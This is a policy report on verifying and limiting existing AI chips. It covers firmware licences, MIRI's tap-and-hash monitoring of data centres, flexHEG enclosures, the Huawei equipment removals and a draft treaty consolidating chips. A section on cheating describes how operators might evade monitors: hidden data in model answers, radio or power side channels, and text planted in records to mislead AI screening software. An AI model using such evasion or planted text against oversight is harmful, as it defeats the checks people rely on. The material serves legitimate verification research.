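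Nvidia's historical examples are weaker than its main argument. It praises the "speed and unity" of the response to Spectre and Meltdown too generously, since some of the microcode was faulty and the US government was notified late. Its other example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device that gave the government a way to read users' messages. The chip's best-known flaw, published by the researcher Matt Blaze in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. This flaw is stronger evidence that smugglers could evade a licence check than that the check would harm honest owners.

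CNAS made the main case for licensing in January 2024, before Nvidia's post. It argued that operating licences require neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. Owners would know about the licence, as they do with paid software, and the rules would apply mainly to data-centre chips, leaving out most scanners and games consoles. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues would make their design open source so that customers and foreign governments could inspect it. In a later paper, CNAS (2024) acknowledged that hardware controls can take undesirable as well as desirable forms.

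Openness answers the complaint about secrecy, but a regulator can still stop an owner from using a chip by withholding its licence. There is also still a risk of a single point of failure. Nvidia already guards a key that could sign a harmful update, but owners would have to install that update. If the regulator's system failed, licensed chips would stop without anyone doing anything. Petrie proposes backup keys and licences that last longer than a network failure. Another proposal is to require signatures from several regulators. That makes licences harder to forge, but if every regulator had to sign, any one of them could shut the chips down by refusing.

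Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote disabling is political, because many states would not accept a foreign power's control over their chips. The H20 summons supports this view, since a regulator called Nvidia in over the mere suggestion of a remote off switch. The Chip Security Act would not require such a switch. Firmware licensing for chips already abroad would meet the same suspicion, and the owners could refuse to install it.

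## Adding monitoring hardware to existing AI data centres

Firmware changes depend on a chipmaker to write them and an owner to install them. An alternative is to leave the chips as they are and install monitoring equipment in the building around them. Most of this equipment could not stop a chip from working, but it could show a foreign government how the owner had been using the chip. Its main purpose would be to verify compliance with a treaty such as the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

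The main plan for adding monitoring hardware to existing AI data centres comes from Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of very advanced AI. Cankaya presents the design as a draft and invites corrections, and nobody has yet built the whole system.

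### What the MIRI design would install

The design assumes that the two sides distrust each other completely. The data centre's operator, backed by its own government, may be running forbidden work, and the inspector, who acts for a rival government, may be trying to steal the operator's models.

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. Stock exchanges already use taps to record trading, and Deutsche Börse's Frankfurt system has 60 devices for capturing its traffic. Cankaya would put taps on the links that carry users' requests and the model's answers between each group of a few hundred accelerators and the outside world, and would close every other route in or out. The much faster links between the chips carry mostly raw numbers and need no taps if the group only runs finished models.

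The tap sends the inspector only hashes, which are short codes produced from the data by a standard calculation. Any change to the data changes the code, and nobody can recover the data from the code. The operator keeps the original traffic and a manifest listing which job each stretch of traffic belongs to. Because the inspector already holds the hashes, the operator can't rewrite the record later.

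The two sides check the record by re-running a random sample of jobs in a separate evaluation environment. This is a small set of computers, perhaps three racks, inside the operator's building and with no ordinary network connection. The operator, the inspector and a third party each supply their own machines, and the environment releases a verdict only if the machines' results match.

All of this depends on physical security, because an operator could otherwise run another cable around the tap. Guards and cameras would watch who enters and which devices they touch, and sensors would detect suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors would also examine random samples of the monitoring equipment.

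### Why it needs no new chip

Cankaya advises against trying to design a monitoring chip that both governments would trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering only the trace chemicals in its silicon, a change that even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades on jointly trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) likewise finds that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering during design and manufacture.

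MIRI's design instead lets each side use chips that only it trusts. A passive splitter, made by fusing two glass fibres, sends the same light to both sides, so each can check what the other's device has transmitted. The splitter contains no electronics, and either side can examine it under a microscope.

Re-running an AI job to check the answer that the operator declared requires a powerful accelerator, which the inspector may not trust. A small, simple computer therefore sends the accelerator only the inputs, then compares the accelerator's answer with the declared one. A sabotaged accelerator could not fake a match because it never receives the declared answer.

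### One request, from the data centre to the verdict

Suppose a company asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request would go through the system as follows:

1. The request enters through a tapped link, and the model's summary leaves the same way. The tap sees both only as part of a stream of mixed traffic.
2. The tap hashes each batch of traffic and sends the hashes out on a split fibre. The operator and the inspector both store them and note when they arrived.
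3. The operator recalculates the hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It then stores the original traffic and adds the job to its manifest.
4. Some time later, the inspector picks hashes at random, including one from this job, and sends the list to the evaluation environment over a one-way link.
5. The operator supplies the matching traffic, and each side's machine checks that it produces the same hash.
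6. The machines re-run the request on the declared model and compare the result with the recorded summary.
7. Screening software checks that the model is on the approved list and that the treaty allows this use.
8. If the machines agree that nothing is wrong, they release only a notice that those hashes passed.

The inspector learns that the job was legitimate but never sees the contract. An operator that can't produce matching traffic fails the check. If a re-run gives a different answer, an investigation follows, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. An investigation also follows if the machines disagree, and the check produces no result.

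The re-run must reproduce the original arithmetic exactly, because chips round numbers, which makes the result depend on the order of additions. The operator therefore has to record the chip model, the exact AI model, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so this adds little record-keeping.

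### How many jobs an inspector must re-run

The number of checks depends on how rare a violation the inspector wants to catch, and hardly at all on the size of the data centre:

chance of catching at least one violation = 1 − (1 − share of jobs in violation)^(number of checks)

If 0.1% of jobs broke the rules, 3,000 random checks would catch at least one with 95% probability. The arithmetic is the same as for spot checks of serial numbers, but a small share of AI jobs can still be a large number. The 200,000-GPU fleet in Cankaya's example handles about 17 billion requests a day, of which 0.1% is 17 million. If 3,000 checks a day found no violations for 30 days, that would rule out a steady violation rate above about 0.0033%, or roughly 570,000 requests a day.

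Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the evaluation environment. They let an operator prove it did a calculation as declared without revealing the data. One system needs 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce nearly 11,000 proofs a day, enough to rule out a violation rate above 0.028%. But leading models are much larger, and these proofs don't yet reproduce the rounding of real AI chips.

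### Fingerprinting all traffic in and out

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, April 2026), an Oxford research paper, describes the tap in more detail. Every link between a data centre and the outside would have a gateway, just inside the point where the operator decrypts incoming traffic.

The gateway has to do more than hash, because an operator could hide messages in the way it sends data. The sender can freely choose some of the fields in each internet packet's header. A client that chose between port 5000 and port 5001 could send one hidden bit per request, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 requests a second. The gateway overwrites such fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries much less information.

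The estimates below are for a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second.

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Outbound traffic | 40 gigabytes a second |
| Operator's record of outbound traffic | 1,260 petabytes a year |
| Hashes | Up to 200 petabytes a year |
| Disks for the operator's record | About €22.5 million |

These figures are deliberately pessimistic, since they assume that every token is sent in its own message with about 200 bytes of packaging. Hashing 100 messages together would cut the hashes to 2 petabytes and also protect users' privacy. If each hash covered a single token, an inspector could calculate the hashes of all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and use them to read the answers.

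The disk cost covers about 45,000 bare drives, but not backups or the servers needed to run the drives. Even several times that sum would be small compared with the $3.4 billion that the GPUs would cost at the average price of Megaspeed's imports.

The only prototype so far is a software simulation that ran at about 39 megabits a second, and the example data centre would need a system roughly 8,000 times faster. Hashing at that speed should not be difficult, because a reconfigurable chip costing about $4,000 could do it with about 13% of its circuits. Rewriting headers is harder, though other researchers have done it at 100 gigabits a second with a modified network switch. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device.

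### Adding a processor that checks the work

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a proposal from Petrie and colleagues, would put the monitor much closer to the chip. It would use a sealed enclosure with a second processor, called the "guarantee processor", to observe the accelerator's data and repeat a sample of its calculations. This processor could then sign a statement such as "this model took fewer than X operations to train" without revealing anything else about the model.

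Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare places to put the processor. Several would suit machines already in use.

| Position | Fits existing machines? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Spare expansion slot | Yes, if the server has one free | Other components could pass it false readings |
| Replacement management module | Yes, on servers with a removable module | It is off the main data path, so an owner could deceive it more easily |
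| Replacement network card | Yes, with the operator's help | Large cloud companies would have to rework their own network systems |
| Inside the AI chip or its memory | No | It has to wait for new chips |

Petrie and Aarne prefer the network card because data travelling to chips in other servers has to pass through it. A card could also read the accelerator's memory directly, although Nvidia's confidential-computing mode currently blocks outside devices from doing so. An owner using that mode would need a change from Nvidia as well as a new card.

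A flexHEG processor can monitor more than a tap at the edge of the building can, but both sides have to trust it. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and letting outsiders examine randomly chosen units, or using three processors from different makers that vote on each result. MIRI's approach seems better for machines already in use because it avoids the need for joint trust and nobody has to open the servers, but it requires permanent guarding.

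### Seals, cameras and enclosures

Inspectors could make installed accelerators tamper-evident with fairly ordinary equipment. They would put a numbered seal across each server's cover and its connections, photograph the seal, and point cameras at the racks. On later visits they would compare a random sample of seals with the photographs. Data centres typically have cameras already, and nuclear inspectors have long experience with seals.

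Attackers have apparently found ways to defeat some Cold War seal designs. Petrie and Aarne reply that it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed. That is a fair answer for a treaty concerned with large training runs, which need thousands of chips, but seals would do little to protect a single chip's secret key.

A stronger enclosure would respond to a break-in, for example by wiping its keys or sending a damaging voltage through the chip. An enclosure must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each B200. Air cooling needs openings that an attacker might exploit, while liquid cooling needs pipes through the enclosure's wall or a heat exchanger built into it.

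Repairs are probably a bigger problem for seals than break-ins. Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, based on a Meta training run. At that rate, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have 48 failures a day, and a technician would have to break a seal for each one that needed hands-on repair. A sealed server with eight GPUs would have a failure about every nine months, and a sealed rack of 72 about once a month.

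One remedy is to seal spare accelerators into each rack so that it keeps working when a few fail. This suits Nvidia's 72-GPU racks better than Google's TPU clusters, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between the others.

### Installing the equipment

Cankaya leaves the installation procedure for later work, and lists fitting the taps securely and supplying them with power as open questions. The design's requirements still imply an order of work:

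1. The operator and the inspector agree on which chips belong to each group, trace every cable and block unused connections.
2. The operator moves the group's work elsewhere.
3. Technicians unplug the outside links and reconnect them through the taps.
4. The operator fills the group's memory with random data from the inspector, to remove hidden programs and earlier results.
5. Both sides run test jobs, seal the cabinets and begin guarding them.

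Filling the working memory takes tens of minutes, and filling the built-in drives takes hours. If the whole job took each group offline for a day, the data centre would lose about 0.27% of its yearly output. That is well within MIRI's target of keeping the system's cost below 10% of the monitored hardware's, and ideally below 1%. The data centre could take one group offline at a time, so customers might hardly notice.

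Labour is harder to estimate because nobody seems to have timed the work. The roughly 20 million chips sold by autumn 2025 would form about 67,000 groups of 300. If a team could fit taps to two groups a day, 100 teams could finish in 16 months. Enclosures would take far more work because technicians must handle every server. If a team could enclose eight servers a day, each with eight chips, 100 teams would need more than 12 years, and 1,000 teams would need about 15 months.

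Liquid cooling makes servers still harder to retrofit, but not outside network links, which technicians can reach without touching the coolant. To change a network card or enclose a server, they may have to pull the server out of the rack, disconnect its coolant lines and test for leaks afterwards. Technicians who can do this are also in demand for building new data centres. The inspection teams would need people from several countries, so that they could watch each other as well as the operator.

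All of this requires access to the building, so the operator must agree or its government must compel it. Operators would worry about outages and stolen models. Their customers might also object, because the operator would have to keep a copy of everything they sent and received, for a year in the Oxford estimate. The inspector never sees these records in readable form, but they would be an attractive target for ordinary hackers.

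### How long it would take

Published estimates range from weeks to nearly a decade, largely because they cover different parts of the job.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cankaya | Deploying taps and evaluation environments | Weeks or months, as a requirement and not a forecast |
| Petrie and Aarne | Tamper-evident enclosures for existing accelerators | 1 to 3 years |
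| Petrie and Aarne | Retrofitted flexHEG, if it is easy to integrate | 2 to 4 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | Building flexHEG into new chips and replacing old ones | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| MIRI | Retrofitting secure monitoring, once it exists, to chips that are already tracked | 1 to 2 years |
| Aarne and colleagues | Developing chip controls that can withstand covert attacks by a state | 2 to 5 years |
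| Aarne and colleagues | Spreading those controls through new chips | About 4 more years |

MIRI's estimate of one to two years does not include the time needed to develop the hardware. If development took the two to five years that Aarne and colleagues allowed in their 2024 report for CNAS, a retrofit would take three to seven years in total, compared with six to nine for new chips. Aarne and colleagues also thought less secure versions might be ready within months. Scher and Thiergart are somewhat more optimistic about flexHEG in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

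Many of the chips in use when development began would be retired before anyone installed the equipment. This delay matters less for taps because they attach to the network. An operator could replace the chips and keep the taps, at least until it upgraded to faster links. Inspections and camera monitoring need no development and could begin at once.

### Ways to cheat, and the designers' replies

The largest known leak is through the model's answers. If a re-run can't reproduce an answer exactly, the inspector has to tolerate small differences, and an operator can use these to hide data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 busy GPUs, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Their main remedy is to make re-runs reproduce answers exactly. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released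 software that does this for a leading model, apparently with little loss of speed, so the remedy looks practical.

An operator could also send data out by radio, sound or power cable. MIRI's design is meant to keep such channels below about a kilobit a second with shielding, filters and jamming. At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but a one-kilobyte message would take only eight seconds, so an operator could still benefit from secret work that produces a short, valuable answer. Workers assemble the best power-line filters in small numbers and mostly by hand, and Cankaya wants simpler versions that factories could mass-produce.

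Taps at the edge of a building can't detect secret work whose results stay inside. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose adding power meters and other sensors, then comparing the total computing implied by the readings with the jobs the operator declared. They find that taps and sensors could both work with existing chips, but the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. They expect determined states to get around both until engineers have developed and tested them much further. Their plan therefore also relies on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies, which need no new technology.

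Training is harder to monitor than answering requests, because one training run can span a whole cluster and sends huge amounts of data between chips. Inspectors would have to treat the cluster as a single group or tap its fastest links. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the links instead. A group of 128 chips could keep its fast internal connections but have only a slow link to the outside, fast enough for text but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a larger training run. Inspectors would not need to see code, but they would still have to guard the cables.

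Screening software must also assess what a job was for, which re-running the job can't establish. AI systems could read the sampled records, but an operator might plant text in the records to mislead them. Cankaya replies that inspectors can re-examine old records with better software, so a cheat would have to fool future systems too. This deters cheating, but only for as long as the operator has to keep the records.

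Accidental faults may cause as much trouble as cheating. A stray cosmic ray can change a bit in memory, and the resulting mismatch looks the same as a false declaration. If inspectors checked a million jobs a day and one in 100,000 failed by accident, they would get ten false alarms a day. Cankaya proposes a long trial to learn what normal faults look like, followed by agreed steps in which the operator discloses more and more until the cause is clear. The two governments would have to agree on those steps before the first alarm, because an operator accused of cheating has a strong incentive to blame the equipment.

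## Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from telephone networks

Taps and seals leave AI chips running, so a government that wanted the chips out of use would have to order their owners to remove them. The nearest precedent is the removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment from American and British telephone networks. The equipment worked, phone companies had bought it lawfully, and millions of customers relied on it. Both governments ordered its removal because they feared the Chinese state could use the two Chinese manufacturers to spy on the networks or disrupt them.

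Neither the United States nor Britain has finished removing the equipment. The American law dates from early 2020. By June 2026, carriers had certified the work as complete in 53 of 126 projects, according to the *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator. Britain has until the end of 2027 and publishes no overall count.

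### The American programme and its funding

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 required the FCC to reimburse carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of Huawei and ZTE equipment. FCC rules require carriers that receive certain federal subsidies to remove the equipment, and any other carrier that accepts the reimbursement must remove it too. Nearly all recipients of the reimbursement had two million customers or fewer when they applied, and many are rural.

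The carriers themselves listed the equipment in their networks and estimated the cost of replacing it, using either an FCC catalogue of standard prices or their own documented figures. They report progress every 90 days and account twice a year for what they have removed and bought. The FCC's contractor, Ernst & Young, helps check claims against invoices and can inspect sites. A carrier that left a unit off its list would be making a false declaration, but probably only an inspection would reveal the omission.

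Congress first provided $1.9 billion, but the FCC had approved $4.98 billion in costs. Smaller carriers received about 39.5% of their approved amounts, and Level 3, a larger network company, received nothing. The law gave each carrier one year from its first payment to finish the whole job, even with only partial funding. Only five carriers had finished by January 2024, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC* (2024).

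In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. The FCC raised the smaller carriers' funding to 100% and moved their deadline to May 8, 2026. Level 3 got the remainder, which covered about 30% of its costs, and has until May 2027. The FCC has since repaid the loan from a $3.572 billion auction of radio spectrum (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction Pays Off Rip-and-Replace*). The companies that bought the spectrum therefore paid for about 62% of the programme's budget.

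### The work at a site

Replacing the equipment on a phone mast usually goes like this:

1. The carrier orders equipment from another maker and gets permission to work on the site, which may be on federal land or belong to a landlord.
2. A crew installs the new equipment while the old equipment carries on handling calls.
3. The carrier tests the new equipment and moves customers over to it.
4. The crew switches off the old equipment and takes it down.
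5. A disposal company destroys it, and the carrier keeps the records as proof.

Running old and new equipment side by side protects the service but takes extra space, power and staff. This is harder still in the core, the central systems that identify customers and route their traffic. According to Mobile World Live, the British operator BT had to move 30 million customers off Huawei's core while building a new 5G network, a job it called "unprecedented in terms of scale, cost and complexity".

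American carriers must destroy the old equipment so that it can never work again, and keep documents proving they did. The FCC has begun to penalise carriers without that proof. Utah Broadband admitted that it could not confirm it had properly destroyed its equipment and agreed to pay $11,000, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty for Stealth Communications, which had refused to let inspectors into two premises.

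These sums are tiny compared with the programme's funding, which averages somewhat under $40 million a project. The FCC has a stronger threat, because a carrier that fails to correct a violation must repay everything it received and may also lose other federal subsidies. That could put a small rural company out of business, so the FCC may be reluctant to do it over a few missing pieces of equipment.

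### How much American carriers have removed

The 53 certified projects make up 42% of the total. Carriers had begun the final paperwork, known as closeout, for 22 projects and completed it for 12.

Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) compares the 53 with 13 in the previous report, from December 2025. The real increase may be smaller, because an earlier Broadband Breakfast article, *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions*, describes the 13 as participants that had started closeout, and the comparable figure for June is 22.

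The 42% is the share of projects finished. A carrier with one mast left to clear counts as unfinished, so the share of equipment removed is probably higher. By the end of May 2026 the FCC had approved only $1.49 billion in claims, or 30% of the money available, but carriers may claim for work long after doing it. The number of Huawei and ZTE units still switched on would matter most for security, but nobody publishes it.

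### What held the work up

Money was the main obstacle until 2025. Since then carriers have mostly blamed supply, according to the status reports they file with the FCC.

| Problem | Share of carriers reporting it, December 2025 | Share, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting replacement equipment | 17% | 35% |
| Shortage of workers | 9% | 15% |
| Weather | 4% | 15% |
| Permits and access to sites | not given | 11% |

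Some of the increase may arise because carriers stop filing once they certify that they have finished, so those in difficulty make up a larger share of the later figures. The FCC's reviews no longer seem to be a serious cause of delay, since the agency took about two weeks on average to process a claim in early 2026.

A carrier that needs more time must show that the delay is not its fault. On May 1 the FCC granted extensions to 26 companies, half of them for supply problems, seven for permits and three for weather. Late disposal services contributed to the delays, and some equipment in Alaska had to travel by helicopter. In June the FCC gave four more carriers another three to six months, according to Neenan (2026), in *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*. Some of their Alaskan sites could not be reached in winter.

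Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension Requests* (2026) reports that the FCC denied an extension to a Texas school district that had cited a global shortage of computer memory but had not explained how the shortage stopped it from finishing. The article also mentions a warning from the Competitive Carriers Association, a trade group, that the May deadline could disrupt rural phone service. The group's members had an interest in more time, but the risk was real, because a carrier that switched off its old equipment before the new equipment worked would cut off its customers. The FCC evidently preferred late removals to outages.

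### The British directions

Britain announced in July 2020 that it would remove Huawei from its 5G networks. American sanctions had cut Huawei off from the chip technology it relied on, and British security officials concluded that they could no longer manage the risk from its products. Operators had to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after December 31, 2020, and had until the end of 2027 to remove it from their networks, according to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*. ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn* reports that the minister responsible expected this to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by up to two years. Unlike the American carriers, British operators have had to pay for the removal themselves.

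The UK government needed a new law to make the decision binding, and it issued legal directions to 35 operators only in October 2022. Its *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* sets the deadlines.

| Deadline | What operators had to do |
|---|---|
| October 14, 2022 | Stop installing Huawei equipment in 5G networks, except to maintain what was there |
| One week later | Give the government full details of all Huawei equipment in use or planned |
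| January 28, 2023 | Stop using it in mobile networks that serve sites important to national security |
| July 31, 2023 | Limit it to 35% of 5G access networks, by sites and by traffic |
| October 31, 2023 | Limit it to 35% of full-fibre broadband networks |
| December 31, 2023 | Stop using it for core functions |
| December 31, 2025 | Stop using its high-speed transmission equipment in the core |
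| December 31, 2027 | Stop using it anywhere in 5G networks |

The one-week deadline for an inventory suggests the government expected operators to know what equipment they had. The government defined the equipment broadly, as anything containing hardware, software or firmware made by or for Huawei, except consumer devices and parts that do not process data.

The direction also restricts equipment still awaiting removal. Huawei's staff can connect to a network remotely only while the operator's staff watch. Operators must have Huawei's software updates evaluated before installing them, except for emergency fixes. AI chips awaiting removal would need similar interim rules, because the suspect hardware would keep running during a withdrawal that takes years.

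The direction bans use of the equipment in British networks but sets no requirements for what operators do with it after removal, so an operator could comply by selling it abroad. The ban is enough to protect British networks, but a treaty to reduce computing power would have to rule out resale, as it would in a buyback.

### Progress in Britain

BT, which owns the mobile network EE, has published the most detail about removing Huawei equipment. It started in Hull in May 2021 and had about 12,000 of its 18,000 masts and rooftops to work through, according to ISPreview (2021). BT put the cost of complying at £500 million, or roughly £42,000 a site if all of it went on masts. In March 2026 its technology chief said Huawei was completely out of its 5G radio network and largely out of 4G, according to The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit* (2026). BT therefore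 cleared at most about 200 sites a month over that period.

BT had more trouble with its network core. The UK government had originally wanted Huawei out of network cores by January 2023, but it moved the deadline to the end of that year because a few operators might otherwise have had outages, according to its *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). BT still missed the deadline, risking a fine of up to 10% of turnover. By then it had moved over 99% of its core traffic off Huawei equipment, and the rest was on old 2G and 3G networks, according to Bloomberg's *BT falls short of Huawei rip out deadline*. Mobile World Live's *BT set to complete Huawei removal by end March* adds that BT was still building a replacement for a Huawei system that managed customers' data bundles.

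There is little public evidence for the industry as a whole. Under the UK government's *Monitoring direction under s.105Z12 of the Communications Act 2003*, Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, collects equipment lists and percentages that the operators calculate themselves. It reports to the minister, who decides whether operators have complied. When somebody asked Ofcom in March 2026 for a list of breaches by the big four mobile companies, it replied that it held no such list and that security exceptions might apply to future requests (Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026)). Ofcom's report on the final deadline is due on March 31, 2028.

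An analyst quoted in *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, 2026) blames the removal of Huawei equipment for London's 5G falling behind that of other British cities, though one analyst's view doesn't rule out other causes. In a policy paper, the UK government acknowledges an advisory council's finding that removing risky suppliers has left operators more dependent on the few that remain.

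### The European Union

Since 2020, the EU has relied on recommended security measures for 5G, which left the decisions to national governments. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a binding law (Charalambous and Michael, 2026, *The spotlight on suppliers*). The law would give mobile operators 36 months to remove equipment from high-risk suppliers.

National governments have since weakened the proposal. In May, Germany and Spain opposed compulsory removal. By September, governments wanted a deadline that could vary with the risk and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. In early December, they dropped a plan to designate countries such as China as security risks, but kept the power to ban or remove an individual supplier's equipment (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such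 as China as cyber security*). The law is still under negotiation.

The two sides also disagree about the cost. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile industry's trade association, put it at €30–40 billion in a report that seven groups of operators commissioned. That is about three times the Commission's estimate of €10–13 billion. Mediasat's *Відмова від Huawei обійдеться операторам ЄС утричі дорожче, ніж рахував Брюссель* (2026) explains that the Commission counted only mobile networks, while GSMA Intelligence also included fixed broadband and the links between sites. For mobile networks alone, the industry's estimate is €16–22 billion, about 1.7 times the Commission's.

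Much of the remaining gap probably comes from equipment that operators would have replaced anyway. Strand Consult, a consultancy that has long disputed the industry's estimates, argues that operators can swap suppliers during normal upgrades, according to Telepolis.pl's *Miliardy na wymianę chińskiego sprzętu. Operatorzy i analitycy spierają się o koszty*. This argument is good when the deadline is far enough away, but much weaker for equipment bought the year before. BT's missed deadline also casts doubt on Strand's claim that Britain proves removal can be painless.

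### Replacing chips and removing chips

Some of these obstacles would not apply to AI chips. BT's crews had to visit 12,000 masts, whereas most AI chips are in large data centres, where winter would not stop the work. The phone companies, like the big cloud companies, are known businesses with inventories, and neither programme was designed to find an owner who kept its equipment secret.

At the average price of Megaspeed's imports, the American programme's $4.98 billion would buy about 146,000 chips, or 0.7% of those sold by autumn 2025. A government that ordered chips removed without securing the money first could expect its programme to stall at the start, as the FCC's did, whether or not the Constitution required it to pay.

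Britain allowed almost seven and a half years between announcing the removal and the final deadline. Nearly all the AI chips in use at the start of a period that long would have worn out by its end, so Britain's first step, a ban on new purchases, would matter even more for chips than for telephone equipment.

Phone companies could also buy equivalent equipment from Ericsson and Nokia, so the government could take Huawei's away without customers losing service. The same approach would work for a chip with a dangerous flaw, or one from a maker that a government distrusted, provided another company could supply enough substitutes.

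If AI chips were withdrawn to reduce computing power, they would not be replaced, so owners could not run old and new chips side by side and then move their customers over. Some work would have to stop, and customers would compete for the chips still running. GSMA Intelligence expects the loss of Chinese suppliers to raise the price of mobile network equipment in Europe by 24%, even with other makers ready to sell. The price of computing would probably rise by more, and anyone who had held back chips would profit.

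## A draft treaty to gather, switch off or destroy AI chips

A treaty to limit AI development would have to cover every large group of AI chips, whoever owns them. In November 2025 four MIRI researchers published a full draft of one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, it is the only one that would gather existing chips into monitored buildings. Most of the chips could keep working there. Switching chips off is a fallback for when inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, and destruction is mainly for scrapped chips and the chips of countries that break the rules or leave the treaty.

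The draft treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It is based on the view that nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and it seeks a halt that could last for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council. A technical body under them would run the inspections.

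The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴, so training it again would be illegal. People could keep using existing models.

### Why the limit is 16 chips

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored building. The drafters chose 16 partly because of how long a smaller cluster would need for a forbidden training run:

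time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × share of peak speed achieved)

An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, and the drafters assume that training achieves half of that. Sixteen chips would then need about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach 10²² operations. An owner of 16 unmonitored chips could therefore do some training without the required approval, but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, where the draft's outright ban begins.

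The other reason was to leave hobbyists alone. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and few individuals own that many. The limit would affect small companies and universities more. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are just within the limit, but a single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s is over it, because each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

A cluster also counts as too large if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount on 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links faster than 25 gigabits a second or work on the same job. Owners may not split up a cluster to get under the limit.

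### From declaration to a monitored building

The draft gives each country 120 days to find its large clusters and bring them under monitoring. The process would go roughly like this:

1. Owners declare every cluster above the limit to their own government.
2. The government compares the declarations with the sales records of chipmakers, server makers and distributors, and investigates the gaps.
3. It gives the technical body a register with each cluster's location, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and updates it every 90 days.
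4. Foreign inspectors visit the sites and check a sample of the sales records.
5. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents generally stay where they are and receive monitoring equipment. Clusters below 1,000 move to a larger site, and their owners use them remotely.
6. Anyone who wants to move chips later gives 14 days' notice and waits for approval, and inspectors may watch the move.

For clusters between 1,000 and 10,000, the outcome would depend on whether the site could be made secure.

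Governments would need wide powers for the second step. The appendix on locating chips suggests interviewing people who build and cool data centres, watching repair shops and smuggling networks, and having police pose as buyers or sellers of chips. It also proposes paying owners who come forward, and the draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors would visit places that use unusual amounts of power, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody had turned them into data centres.

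A country that suspected another of hiding chips could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious weakness because those two countries are the most able to hide a large project. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters took as their model, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it.

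### Two timetables

The notes to the consolidation article suggest dealing with the largest clusters first, and the appendix gives a faster version of this approach. The last column of the table shows how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Deadline in the notes | Deadline in the appendix | Time to reach 10²⁴ |
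|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 10 | Day 1 | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 40 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Not given | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Not given | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Not given | Year 2 | 2 years |

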